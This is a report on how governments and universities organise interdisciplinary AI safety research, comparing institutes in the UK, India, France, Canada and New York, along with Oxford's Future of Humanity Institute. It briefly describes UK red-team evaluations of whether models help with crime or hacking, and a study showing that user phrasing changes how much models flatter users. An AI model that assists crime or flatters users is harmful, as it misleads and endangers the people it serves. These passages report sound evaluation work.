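*Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success* (Bromham, Dinnage and Hua, 2016) examined all 18,476 proposals submitted to a large Australian grant scheme between 2010 and 2014. Applicants had to choose from 1,238 research fields and give each chosen field a percentage. The researchers scored each proposal's breadth from 0 to 1 with a method biologists use to measure the variety of species in a habitat, so a project split evenly between biology and art scored higher than one split between biochemistry and genetics.

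Broader proposals were less likely to get money. The fitted relationship was:

Chance of funding = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × breadth))

This gives a chance of about 20.5 per cent for a proposal in a single field and 14.7 per cent for one of maximum breadth. Between breadths of 0.25 and 0.75, the chance falls from about 19 to 16 per cent. The pattern held in nearly all fields, and it remained when the researchers accounted for the applicants' universities.

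Bromham and colleagues could not say whether the reviewers were unfair or the proposals were worse. Reviewers from one field may be unable to judge the parts of a project outside it, but a project that combines fields may also be less focused. Bammer, in *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded?*, favours the explanation that the problem lies with review. She argues that specialists may not be equipped to judge how a project plans to combine its disciplines, and that different kinds of mixed research may need different kinds of review.

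The study measured the breadth of each proposal's subject matter, so it provides little evidence about teams. One person can propose a project that covers three fields, and the number of lead researchers on a proposal was barely correlated with its breadth (0.09). Proposals with more lead researchers did slightly better. An AI safety institute with its own budget doesn't have to win a grant for each project, but it could repeat the same mistake internally if a committee of engineers chooses its studies.

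### Fewer papers, more citations

In *Prominent but Less Productive* (2017), Erin Leahey, Christine Beckman and Taryn Stanko studied almost 900 scientists at American university research centres and their 32,000 published articles. Scientists whose work combined more distant disciplines published fewer papers, but their papers received more citations. Leahey and her colleagues suggested that people need time to learn another field and to work with colleagues who think differently, and that papers that combine disciplines may also have a harder time in review.

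An institute can produce fewer papers if they are better. Delay is a bigger problem, because a company may give the institute access to a model for only three weeks. Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a paper that covers two fields has more potential readers who could cite it.

Sidney Xiang, Daniel Romero and Misha Teplitskiy (2025) analysed about 129,000 manuscripts submitted to 62 science and engineering journals. Manuscripts that cited work from several fields were slightly more likely to be accepted, while those whose topic spanned several fields were slightly less likely. Both differences were around one percentage point for a typical increase in breadth, which is too small to determine how a government should design an institute.

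The effects on careers look larger. Enrico Berkes and colleagues (2024) followed about 154,000 people with biomedical doctorates. Of the 1 per cent whose early work was the most interdisciplinary, half had stopped publishing within about eight years. Among moderately interdisciplinary researchers, it took more than 20 years for half to stop. Some may have left for good jobs outside research, but the gap is a reason for a young scientist to be careful.

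Researchers who keep mixing disciplines may do well in the end. Ye Sun and colleagues (2021) examined 44,419 British research grants and compared similar researchers with mixed and specialised funding records. Those with mixed records published papers that had less impact in the short run, but they later won more grants and more money. The comparison included only people who had already won grants, so it may miss many who gave up.

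For an AI safety institute, these findings matter more for staffing than for its mandate. To attract a young psychologist, an institute may have to offer a longer contract, or at least a manager who can recognize good work in her field.

### Distance between universities

In *Collaborative Research Across Disciplinary and Organizational Boundaries* (2005), Jonathon Cummings and Sara Kiesler distinguished between combining disciplines and combining universities, which projects often do at once. They studied 62 projects that the US National Science Foundation had funded in 1998 and 1999. Projects led by people from more disciplines reported as many good results as the others, but projects spread over more universities had more trouble coordinating and reported fewer good results.

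The projects' leaders reported these results, and a sample of 62 is small. But Cummings and Kiesler found the same problem with distance in a 2007 study of 491 projects. Projects involving several universities did less coordination, such as clearly dividing up responsibilities, and this explained why they achieved less. They later found that people who had worked together before coped better with both distance and differences of discipline.

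This is the most useful evidence for someone designing an institute, because it suggests that some of the difficulty people blame on mixing disciplines comes from mixing employers. A government that keeps its institute purely technical and commissions its social science from four universities may face all of that difficulty. It could avoid much of it by employing social scientists in the same office as the engineers. The evidence comes from university projects that began more than 20 years ago, and video calls have improved since, but a university in another city still has its own contracts, ethics committee and term dates.

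### The genome project's 5 per cent

The Human Genome Project, the international effort to read all of human DNA, is the best-known case of a large technical programme that also paid for social research. James Watson, the first head of the genome office at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), promised in 1988 to spend some of the office's money on studying the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research. The ELSI programme began in 1990 with 3 per cent of NIH's genome budget. Its share soon rose to 5 per cent, which Congress made a legal minimum in 1993. The Department of Energy, the other main American funder, set aside about 3 per cent.

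The programme continued after the genome project ended in 2003, and NIH had spent more than $300 million on it by 2014. Most of the money went to university researchers, who studied privacy, genetic testing, and discrimination by employers and insurers. In 1995 a group connected with the programme recommended barring health insurers from using genetic information against people. Congress partly agreed in 1996, and in 2008 it banned genetic discrimination by health insurers and employers. Federal law still allowed life insurers to discriminate in this way.

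The researchers' share of the credit is hard to judge, because patients' groups and members of Congress campaigned for the same law for 13 years. The programme clearly achieved less in other areas. In 1997 a task force it had helped to set up called for stronger oversight of genetic tests, but in 2025 a federal court struck down the government's latest attempt to provide it.

Critics complained early on that nobody had to act on the research. Others joked that the programme was a job-creation scheme for bioethicists. In 1992 a committee of the House of Representatives found that the programme had no adequate way of turning its studies into policy, and wanted an independent commission. Lori Andrews, the lawyer who chaired the programme's working group, resigned in 1996 after disputes over its money and independence, and the agencies soon dissolved the group. Erik Fisher, who studies science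 policy, concluded in *Lessons Learned from the Ethical, Legal and Social Implications Program* (2005) that the programme's design had given researchers little chance to influence policy or the science itself.

Another complaint was that the genome project paid its own critics. A scholar who depended on its grants could safely study how insurers might misuse a genetic test, but had less reason to ask whether the government should fund the project. Similarly, a sociologist at an AI safety institute who thinks testing frontier models is the wrong priority could have less reason to say so.

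The programme's defenders can reply that it had a different purpose. Most people would feel the effects of genetic information only years later, in clinics and insurance offices, so a sociologist could have changed little in a sequencing laboratory. The programme also did no obvious harm to the technical work, since the genome project finished two years early. But this is weak evidence about mixed teams, because the lawyers and the sequencers mostly worked apart.

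An AI safety institute has less excuse than the genome project for keeping psychologists and engineers apart, because millions of people already use the systems it tests. Five per cent of a €75 million budget would be €3.75 million a year, enough to pay for about 12 people at the UK institute's average cost. Even two psychologists could change what the institute measures if they helped design the tests, whereas twelve who received each test report after the engineers had finished would probably have as little influence as the genome project's ethicists.

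## How public bodies combine disciplines

Who employs a psychologist and who decides what to study largely determine whether she helps design a test or only reads the results. Governments have tried four main arrangements. Britain puts its specialists in mixed teams within a single organisation, India assigns work to units in partner institutions, France coordinates agencies that already existed, and Canada pays outside researchers. New York State has recently added a centre that combines features of several of these.

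### Mixed teams in the UK institute

The UK's AI Security Institute chooses its research within priorities set by the government. According to *Our Research Agenda*, it looks for risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, especially those that the most advanced models make worse. The agenda lists six subjects: hacking, science that could also be used for weapons, crime, autonomous systems, "human influence" (manipulation and persuasion) and "societal resilience" (what happens as AI spreads through the economy and society). The last two would be hard to study without social scientists, and the institute says it has hired specialists in social science as well as in cybersecurity and biology.

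The AI Security Institute employs people from different disciplines itself. Its *About* page gives a budget of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. Narayan (2026) also counted "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech he gave as AI minister in October. Bitkom's figure of more than 250 staff presumably includes people in policy, strategy and operations. The institute does not appear to publish a breakdown by profession, so outsiders can't tell how many of its technical staff are psychologists or biologists, or whether any are doctors.

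The institute's leaders have included people with a strong interest in human behaviour. It named Geoffrey Irving, who had argued in 2019 that AI safety needed social scientists, as chief scientist, and Chris Summerfield, a cognitive neuroscientist from Oxford, as research director. But it said its advisory board was made up of leaders in national security and machine learning, which leaves no obvious place for a doctor or a sociologist.

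The institute's job advertisements give some idea of the social scientists it wants. One post on AI's effects on society was open to specialists in political science, economics, cognitive science, criminology or security studies. The institute preferred candidates who had run experiments on how people use AI, built complex data products or evaluated frontier models. A researcher with those skills can set up much of an experiment without waiting for an engineer. But the preference may put off useful people such as an anthropologist who has spent years watching nurses use software but has never written code.

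In the institute's published examples, specialists and engineers work on the same test from the beginning. To test whether models help criminals, the institute's staff and government partners wrote requests for help with crimes, such as how to hide embezzlement from a company's auditors. They reworded the requests to make a large dataset, ran it on several models, and had another model sort the answers into substantial help, insubstantial help and refusals.

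The institute acknowledged that this test covered only single text messages and measured only whether a model complied. A model can comply and still give useless advice. The institute therefore planned to give models longer tasks and compare their work with that of people using an internet search. Subject experts would write the marking scheme.

The institute combines skills in a similar way in its work on hacking. It had built more than 80 automated tests but found that they often understate what a model can do. It formed joint teams of cybersecurity and AI specialists who question a model by hand and look for the least human help it needs to finish a task. It also planned uplift studies in which less skilled people attempt hacking tasks.

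Engineers working on autonomous systems borrowed fault tree analysis from nuclear power and aviation. They start with an accident and work backwards through the combinations of failures that could cause it. They don't need a nuclear engineer on the team to do this, so a public body can sometimes use a discipline's methods without hiring anyone from it. That works less well when the method depends on judgement, as psychiatric diagnosis does.

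The AI Security Institute has continued its human influence work since the large persuasion experiments. In April 2026 it announced a study showing that the way users phrase their messages affects how much a model flatters them. A week later it announced a partnership with Microsoft on subjects including societal resilience.

### British grants to outside researchers

The UK institute also funds work in fields it may not want to hire for. According to the AI Security Institute's *Strengthening AI Resilience*, 20 outside projects won seed grants of up to £200,000 each to study how to protect infrastructure and social systems such as financial markets, healthcare and transport. The grants total at most £4 million, about 6 per cent of one year's budget.

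Other programmes are more technical. techUK (2025), a trade association for technology companies, describes a Challenge Fund launched in March 2025 for research on testing whether AI systems resist misuse and stay under human oversight. The institute says its grants total more than £15 million.

A grant can fund a transport economist or a hospital researcher who would never move to a government institute. But grant-funded work, like other commissioned research, will mostly be limited to models already on sale, so the grants complement the mixed teams but could not easily replace them.

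### "Safety" becomes "security"

When the UK's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, its partners and subjects changed more than its range of professions. UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute* reported that, under the narrower focus on security and crime, a criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. In a letter about the change, DSIT, the science ministry that then housed the institute, emphasised its work with defence scientists and the National Cyber Security Centre, and said it should also prepare for future risks from AI systems acting without enough human direction.

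Beaumont (2025), the institute's director, wrote in *Our 2025 year in review* that the institute now had "a clearer, more focused remit". His list of achievements still included the persuasion study, an effort to build a multidisciplinary workplace, and a partnership with Google DeepMind that covers people's emotional relationships with AI and AI's effect on the economy.

The institute kept its social scientists but narrowed the questions they can study. A psychologist who studies manipulation still has a place there, and a criminologist probably has a better one than before. A sociologist studying why a model gives lower scores to women's job applications would find that work harder to do there, because ministers left bias out of the institute's new focus.

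### The move to the Cabinet Office

In July 2026 the prime minister broke up DSIT and divided its work among other departments. *Machinery of Government changes*, the government's fact sheet on the reorganisation, says the AI Security Institute would move to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. Responsibility for AI strategy and for the use of AI in public services went there too.

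The move brings the institute closer to the people who need its advice. It also puts the institute in the same department as officials whose job is to get the civil service to use more AI, and who may not welcome a finding that a popular system is unreliable. The move probably also weakened the institute's link to medicine, because DSIT, its former department, had a seat on the governance board of the AI Airlock, the medicines regulator's testing programme.

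The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that moving responsibilities around would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus. The AI Security Institute's leadership changed at about the same time. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, stepped back from her full-time role at the end of September and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). By late November the institute had two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, according to their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

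This shows the main weakness of putting every discipline in one body, though it doesn't show that the research got worse. One government controls the budget, remit and reporting line for all of them. If ministers decided that persuasion was no longer a security matter, the psychologists would have no second employer where they could continue the work.

### India's hub and its partner cells

India chose a hub-and-spoke design for its AI safety institute, with a small central office assigning work to units inside many partner institutions. IndiaAI, the IT ministry division that runs the government's AI programme, announced the institute in January 2025 in *India Takes the Lead*. It wanted research that used Indian data and suited the country's social, economic, cultural and linguistic diversity, an aim that overlaps with sociology.

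The call for partners opened in May 2025, and IndiaAI extended the deadline from June to July. Each chosen institution would set up a "cell", a unit that does work for the institute. The hub would assign work based on each partner's expertise and the subjects it had offered to cover, and could reassign the work as needs changed.

Universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies could all apply, but IndiaAI required every applicant to show technical expertise in AI and to have the necessary infrastructure. A medical college with good psychiatrists but no AI group would have struggled to qualify alone. It could have applied with an engineering institute, since IndiaAI encouraged joint proposals with clearly divided roles.

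IndiaAI also accepted only one proposal from each organisation. A medical school and a computing department at the same university would have had to agree on a joint plan or let one of them apply for the whole university. The rule could encourage proposals that combine disciplines, but the department that already has AI expertise would have the advantage.

IndiaAI does not appear to have published a full list of the institutions that host cells, or said how many people work in them, so outsiders cannot count the engineers, doctors and social scientists. The best available substitute is a set of 13 research projects that IndiaAI chose under the same safety programme, eight in a first round and five in a second. The grants were for specific projects and did not make the winning institutions partner cells.

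Engineering or technology institutes took part in ten of the 13 projects, including the Indian Institutes of Technology in Jodhpur, Roorkee, Delhi, Madras, Mandi and Kharagpur. The projects' subjects included detecting deepfakes, making a model forget data and explaining a model's decisions. The clearest exception was a study of gender bias in language models for farming. It went to Digital Futures Lab, which researches technology and society, and Karya, which produces data for AI. A state forensic service joined one of the deepfake projects. No medical college led any of the 13 projects.

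These choices partly reflect the topics on offer. The second round covered watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. A social scientist could contribute to at least two, but an engineer could plausibly apply for all five.

It is also unclear how much of the institute is running. IndiaAI's 2025 call described it as already established, but ANI's *India Approves 58 AI Centres of Excellence, 543 Data Labs* (2026) reported in July 2026 that it "is being established". The same report said that India had approved 58 AI centres of excellence and 543 data labs, and had identified 762 uses for AI across 62 ministries. The government seems to have promoted the use of AI faster than it has built the body that should test it.

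In September, Hindustan Times' *The door is open* (2026) urged the Indian government to shape AI safety through legislation and set an example for other emerging economies. On 1 October, Hindustan Times' *India must urgently get its own AI Safety Institute* (2026) warned that if India waited, other countries would define what safety means for the developing world. Its title implies that India's existing institute did not yet count as an AI safety institute.

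The design depends on a capable hub. If one cell tests a health chatbot's answers in Tamil and another interviews patients in Chennai, the hub has to make sure that both study the same chatbot and the same kinds of question. Cummings and Kiesler's research on American projects suggests that this coordination suffers most when work is spread over several institutions. A hub with only a few administrators could collect reports that nobody can combine.

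### France's federation of agencies

France formed INESIA from four existing public bodies: ANSSI, the national cybersecurity agency; Inria, the research institute for computer science and applied mathematics; LNE, the national measurement and testing laboratory; and PEReN, a government team of data scientists that helps regulators examine digital platforms.

The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which acts for the prime minister, and the economy ministry's directorate for businesses steer INESIA's joint work. The agenda reflects their responsibilities. INESIA analyses AI risks to national security, supports the application of AI rules, and evaluates the performance and reliability of models.

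INESIA's specialists all keep their existing employers, so the institute could start without hiring anyone. The members' skills also complement one another on technical problems. If INESIA tested an AI agent for a bank, ANSSI's staff could attack it, Inria's could investigate why the attack worked, LNE's could make the test repeatable, and PEReN's could explain the result to a regulator. They would probably understand one another easily, since most of them work with computers and numbers.

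INESIA would find a question about people harder, because none of its four members is a medical or social-science organisation. Two do have medical connections. LNE owns GMED, which assesses medical devices for the European market, and Inria has a joint laboratory with the public hospitals of Paris. INESIA could use these connections to find a doctor, but they give doctors no formal say in what it tests.

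France has public bodies that could supply the doctors and sociologists INESIA lacks. Inserm is the national institute for medical research, and the CNRS, the country's largest public research organisation, employs sociologists, economists and political scientists. INESIA is a federation with no separate legal existence, so adding either body would require a new agreement but no new posts or pay scales. The lack of doctors and sociologists is therefore probably a choice about INESIA's mandate, and ministers could easily broaden the federation if they wanted to.

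INESIA's weak point is that all four members have other work. During a serious cyberattack on French hospitals, ANSSI would need its best people to respond, and a planned AI test would have to wait. The steering offices can set a common programme, but each member's managers still decide which staff to spare. France does not appear to publish how many people the members assign to INESIA, or in which professions, so it is hard to tell whether the members are actively working together or only holding meetings.

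### Canada's grants

Canada gave its AI safety institute C$50 million over five years and split the research between two organisations. The National Research Council, a federal body, carries out projects that the government directs. CIFAR, a research charity, manages about half of the money and supports projects that researchers propose themselves. An office in the industry ministry is responsible for the whole institute.

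To lead its part, CIFAR chose Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist who works on security and privacy in machine learning, and Catherine Régis, a law professor who specialises in health law and policy. A proposal from a lawyer or a health researcher therefore has at least one reader who understands its methods. This may help with the problem that Bromham and colleagues found in Australia, where interdisciplinary proposals won funding less often.

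In 2025 CIFAR announced its first ten projects, each funded with C$100,000 for a year. Computer scientists led most of them, on subjects such as making language models harder to manipulate, but some also involved other fields. One project was about the safety of chemistry laboratories run by AI systems. In another, the legal scholar and economist Gillian Hadfield studied how AI systems could reason about shared norms. A third included a researcher on armed conflict to help detect disinformation campaigns.

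Two larger teams followed. One is working on how courts can deal with AI-generated evidence, and its leaders include Maura Grossman, a lawyer with a doctorate in psychology. The other studies AI systems that treat some dialects unfairly. The grants have reached law, economics, chemistry and conflict studies, but computer science still dominates, and none of the first ten projects was a clinical trial of a chatbot.

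Universities employ most of these researchers, so the researchers can publish freely and use university ethics committees, and professors can keep their permanent posts. Canada can also drop a subject after a year without dismissing anyone.

The difficulty comes when the government needs a particular question answered. CIFAR can announce a theme, but it can't ensure that a good psychologist applies. If a model comes out in March and CIFAR calls for proposals in April, the researchers might begin in the autumn and publish a year later. By then, the company may have replaced the model twice. The National Research Council can react faster, but its own staff are mostly scientists and engineers.

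Each team also writes its own papers, and no team has to combine its work with that of the others. The ministry's office would have to do this, but Canada does not appear to publish how many people work there or what they trained in. If the office employs only a few policy officials, it could receive excellent studies of courts, dialects and chemistry and still be unable to tell a minister which risk matters most.

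### New York's centre at Binghamton University

On 10 November 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul launched the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research, a public body hosted by a university. *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026) reports that the centre will test the most advanced models and develop tools, measurements and standards. More than 80 scientists will take part from their home institutions across the state, so the centre resembles India's network, with a university in place of the ministry.

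The state plans to recruit nationally in these fields:

- the mathematical foundations and limits of AI
- formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification
- complex systems that can act on their own
- hardware security and privacy
- understanding how models work and aligning them with intended goals
- AI for scientific research and biosecurity

Biosecurity could bring in biologists and doctors, and the centre also wants to apply AI to medicine. But that is different from studying whether AI harms patients, and no field on the list is a social science. CBS News' *Gov. Hochul establishes New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research* (2026) mentions tests of whether systems can be manipulated, produce dangerous results or compromise privacy. Engineers could run most of those tests without recruiting volunteers.

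Binghamton University's *Frequently Asked Questions about the Center for AI Responsibility and Research* includes ethical guidelines among the centre's subjects. The university's five examples of its existing AI research include work on hate speech, misinformation and robots that help people with impaired vision. These subjects are all partly social or medical, but four of the five researchers work in computing or electrical engineering and the fifth in management information systems. This suggests that Binghamton may see social problems mainly as subjects for computer scientists, although the examples are not a list of the centre's staff.

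The interim co-directors, Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University, are both computer scientists. Binghamton University's *AI Responsibility and Research* lists "novel technical innovations" in the safety and security of AI as the first aim.

New York could add disciplines to the centre without moving it. Columbia and Cornell both have medical schools and large social-science departments. A psychologist at either could join under the same terms as a computer scientist, and the centre would only have to add psychology to its recruitment plan. The centre has an advantage over INESIA here because its participating scientists already work at universities that employ almost every kind of researcher.

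The centre has an unusual mix of private and state funding. In January, SUNY (2026), the state university system, announced a $30 million gift from donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, and $25 million from the state. Binghamton University says the gift pays for leadership, researchers and research, while the state money is for buildings and equipment. The centre therefore depends on private donors to hire staff. None of this money is known to come from an AI company, which matters because Hochul wants the centre to be an alternative to taking companies "at their word". But $30 million is about what the UK institute spends in four months, and the centre will eventually need another source of money.

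The centre will work with the state office that is preparing to apply New York's new AI law. From January 2027 the law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, and developers it covers will have to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Those reports could show the centre which harms to study, and a doctor or a psychologist might notice different patterns in them than an engineer would. The reports won't give the centre access to unreleased models, so it will probably have to ask the companies for that.

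### The same question in each design

Suppose criminals start using an AI voice system to defraud elderly people of their savings, and a minister wants to know how dangerous the next version will be. Finding out requires engineers to run the system, a fraud investigator to describe how such calls work, and a psychologist to measure whether people fall for them. It also requires an ethics committee to review the study, because the researchers will have to deceive volunteers and explain the deception afterwards.

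The UK institute could begin soonest. It has teams for crime and for human influence, it works with the Home Office, and it may already have the unreleased model. In India, the hub would have to find a cell with the right skills, and if its cells are mostly in engineering institutes, one would need to bring in a psychologist. INESIA's members could examine the voice system thoroughly but would need someone from outside to study the victims. Canada could fund the best fraud researchers in the country and would probably get the most careful study, though perhaps too late for the minister. New York's universities have suitable people, but the state has not yet included them in its plans.

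A team that mixes disciplines therefore seems the best design for urgent tests of unreleased models, and grants suit slower questions, such as how a year of using a companion chatbot affects people. A government can use both, as Britain does. The evidence for this comes mostly from how the bodies are organised, because nobody appears to have compared the quality of their results and only Britain has published large experiments that depended on several disciplines.

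| Design and body | Who sets the agenda | Who employs the specialists | Disciplines so far | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed teams: UK institute | The institute, within government priorities | The institute | Computing, cybersecurity, biology, social science; no published breakdown | One government controls every discipline's budget and remit |
| Hub and spoke: IndiaAI Safety Institute | The IT ministry's hub | Partner institutions | Mostly engineering in related projects; no full list of cells found | A small hub may be unable to combine the results |
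| Federation: France's INESIA | Defence secretariat and economy ministry | The four member bodies | Cybersecurity, computing, mathematics, measurement | Members' other duties can come first |
| Outside grants: Canadian institute | The government for some projects, researchers for others | Mostly universities and the National Research Council | Mostly computing, with some law, economics, chemistry and conflict studies | Slow answers, and nobody has to apply |
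| University-hosted network: New York's centre | Centre leadership, with some requests from the state | Mostly universities across the state | Planned: computing, mathematics, hardware, biosecurity | No social science in the plan, and donors pay for the researchers |

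## University institutes that mix disciplines

A university already employs the psychologists, doctors and philosophers whom a standards laboratory or a cybersecurity agency would have to recruit. Singapore and New York State chose universities to host official AI safety bodies. Many other university institutes study the dangers of AI but have no official role. Some have found it hard to bring departments together, even when their offices are a few minutes apart.

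### Publishing, hiring and teaching

Academics normally decide for themselves what to publish. Officials in Washington could tell the US centre to stop releasing its reports, but a dean who blocked a professor's paper because it embarrassed a minister would probably start a public row about academic freedom. Universities also have doctoral students who can spend three or four years on one question.

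Hiring is harder because most permanent academic posts belong to a department, which wants people who can teach its courses and publish in journals its members respect. Suppose an institute has money for a sociologist who studies how nurses use chatbots. The computer science department may reject her because she can't teach programming, and the sociology department may reject her because she publishes mostly at computing conferences. If both do, the institute may be unable to offer her a permanent post.

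A university can get round this by paying for a whole group at once. The University of Manchester's *£4.7 million investment in AI and trust capability* (2024) describes a team of six lecturers, six postdoctoral researchers and six doctoral students. The Faculty of Humanities got £2.73 million from a central university fund and added £2 million of its own, to be spent over five years. If all 18 stayed for all five years, that would be about £53,000 per person per year, roughly a fifth of what the UK institute spends per employee. Part of the difference is that doctoral students are cheap and the university already has buildings. The lecturers will presumably also teach, so they will have less time for research than full-time staff at a state institute.

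Much university research depends on grants that last about three years. A researcher on such a grant may spend much of the last year looking for another job, and an institute that relies on grants has to study what funders want to pay for.

### Nineteen years in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction from a new technology. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, paid for the first three years. The institute belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy, but its researchers also came from computer science, mathematics and economics.

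FHI was short of money at first. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls in the final report *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that it had only three salaried researchers besides the director and sometimes did less relevant work to pay the bills. Between 2005 and 2016, about a fifth of its funding came from Amlin, a reinsurance company that wanted to know whether insurers' reliance on the same catastrophe models created a shared risk.

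Bostrom's bestseller *Superintelligence* (2014), on the dangers of advanced AI, attracted much larger donors to FHI. In 2018 the foundation Open Philanthropy gave the institute £13.3 million, then the largest donation in the faculty's history. The institute grew to about 40 staff, and philosophers became a minority.

The faculty's rules applied to everyone at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). According to Sandberg, FHI found it nearly impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline belonged to another faculty, and the rules also shut out people without conventional academic careers. Small tasks also took a long time. After a funder and the university had approved one small grant, FHI's staff had to read and write 308 emails before they could spend it.

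In 2020 the faculty stopped FHI from hiring staff or raising money. It made occasional exceptions, but a large part of the £13.3 million remained unspent. FHI's biggest team, which worked on AI governance, left the university in 2021 and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts, and FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

The restrictions also affected work on public health. Early in the pandemic, FHI researchers set up a COVID-19 forecasting project that advised officials in several governments. A philanthropic funder offered to pay to extend the forecasts to the whole world, but the university found the grant too complicated to accept, partly because the project would have hired outside software engineers. A government agency might have had similar trouble, but a small independent charity could probably have hired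 the engineers within weeks.

### What the institute and the university said

The Future of Humanity Institute blamed its closure on "increasing administrative headwinds" in the faculty. In his report, Sandberg called the process "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". Oxford gave no reason for the closure in its statement to the philosophy news site Daily Nous, reproduced in *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*. The university called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers and said that others at Oxford would probably continue the work.

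Bostrom told the journalist Tom Ough, who wrote *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, that Oxford had said it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Oxford has not contradicted this account.

Former staff also told Ough about FHI's own failings. The institute had a reputation for being difficult, and the university reprimanded its staff for using Gmail instead of the official email system and for travelling without risk assessments. FHI once bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, leaving the faculty to pay the monthly charges. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran a training programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote to Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of FHI's relationship with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI did not put enough effort into university politics and several times misjudged how other parts of Oxford would take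 its messages.

A scandal made things worse in January 2023, when Bostrom published and apologized for a 1996 email in which he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people. He had learned that a critic was about to release it. The university suspended him while it investigated and barred him from contacting his colleagues. In August it told him that it did not consider him a racist and thought his apology sincere. Bostrom says the university told him that the email had nothing to do with the closure. The freeze had begun more than two years before the scandal.

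The two sides' accounts are more compatible than their tone suggests. Sandberg attributes the unspent donation partly to the faculty's limited capacity to hire, which fits the reason Bostrom says he was given. An office used to replacing a philosopher occasionally had to serve an organisation that wanted to hire dozens of people quickly, and FHI's leaders had built up little goodwill. This doesn't explain why Oxford failed to give the office more staff or move the institute elsewhere. FHI discussed a transfer to the Faculty of Physics, and its staff suspected that the philosophers had blocked it, but Ough gives no independent evidence for this.

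The faculty and the institute also valued different work. Niel Bowerman, a former assistant director, told Ough that philosophers wanted papers in prestigious journals, while FHI wanted "cool ideas that could improve the world". Ough noted that the Global Priorities Institute, another young organisation with unusually broad interests, had survived in the same faculty, and thought academics could recognise its work more easily. A mixed AI safety institute inside an engineering department could have the same problem if the engineers judged its psychologists by how many papers they published at computing conferences.

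The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) offered contracts of two or three years, because Oxford makes it very hard to dismiss anyone, and extended only about 30 per cent of them. This let its director, Nick Bostrom, take chances on unusual people, but it also meant that the Faculty of Philosophy could close the institute by letting the contracts run out.

### Toronto's council of deans

The University of Toronto chose a different structure for the Schwartz Reisman Institute for Technology and Society, which it founded in 2019 with a C$100 million gift from the financier Gerald Schwartz and the bookseller Heather Reisman. The gift also paid for new buildings. The institute's *SRI Strategic Plan* puts it under a Council of Deans whom the university's president appoints, with representatives of the vice-president for research. If one faculty lost interest or ran short of administrators, the others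 could presumably keep the institute going.

Professors at the Schwartz Reisman Institute also have posts in ordinary departments, so they would still have jobs if it closed, unlike most of the Future of Humanity Institute's staff. But the institute has to persuade people to take part when their departments decide what they teach and whether they are promoted. It says it does this partly through fellowships open to academics and students anywhere in the university.

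Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Schwartz Reisman Institute appoints inaugural director* (2019) shows that the first director, Gillian Hadfield, held posts in law and management. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Research Leadership Team* promised an agenda that covered computer science, the social sciences and the humanities. The leadership has since moved towards computing. The current director, David Lie, is a computer security expert who also holds an appointment in law, and all five academics in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Who We Are* work mainly in computer science or engineering. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, who advises the institute, and two AI safety researchers with chairs funded from 2024 to 2029. A council of deans can keep a single faculty from dominating an institute, but it evidently doesn't guarantee that every discipline stays represented in the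 leadership.

The Toronto institute is also too young for a full comparison with Oxford. It is seven years old and would have to last until 2038 to match FHI. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which a former FHI administrator helped to start in 2012, is older but has not yet lasted as long as FHI did. Toronto's structure looks sturdier, but it has not yet had to survive a scandal or the end of its founding gift.

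### A joint project on chatbots and well-being

The institute's best recent example of interdisciplinary research is Florea AI, a three-year project with US$3.6 million from the Templeton Foundation. Karina Vold, a philosopher at Toronto's institute for the history and philosophy of science, leads it with the computer scientist Ashton Anderson and Louis Tay, a psychologist at Purdue University in Indiana. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes the team's two tasks as finding ways to build chatbots that are good for people psychologically and measuring how chatbots affect their users.

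The team starts from the problem that what users like at the time may not help them later. At a workshop in July 2026, it discussed a paper arguing that users should be able to switch on a mode that developers design and test for long-term results, such as fewer regrets and steady progress towards a goal. The paper did not propose replacing existing assistants or making every model act like a coach.

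A computer science department could build such a mode but would have to guess what "good for people" means. Philosophers have argued about that for centuries but haven't had to turn their answers into a score. Psychologists have scales for measuring well-being but usually can't train a language model. No single department would probably have taken on the whole project. The Toronto team looked outside the university for its psychologist, although Toronto has a large psychology department. Shared interests may matter more than being on the same campus, but research on distance between universities suggests that the team will need to work harder to coordinate.

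In November 2026, Cambridge's Centre for Human-Inspired Artificial Intelligence (CHIA) announced a three-year agreement with the California Institute of Technology's centre for science, society and policy (CHIA, 2026). Caltech contributes expertise in computational social science and AI alignment, and Cambridge contributes a wider range of disciplines. The agreement includes student exchanges and builds on a laboratory the two universities already share.

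### Philosophers and computer scientists in San Diego

On 28 October 2026, the University of California San Diego announced a Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence. Tiffany Fox describes it in *UC San Diego Launches Center for Principled Agentic Intelligence* as a partnership between the university's school of data science and computing and its School of Arts and Humanities. It will study AI agents, particularly how people can tell whether to trust them.

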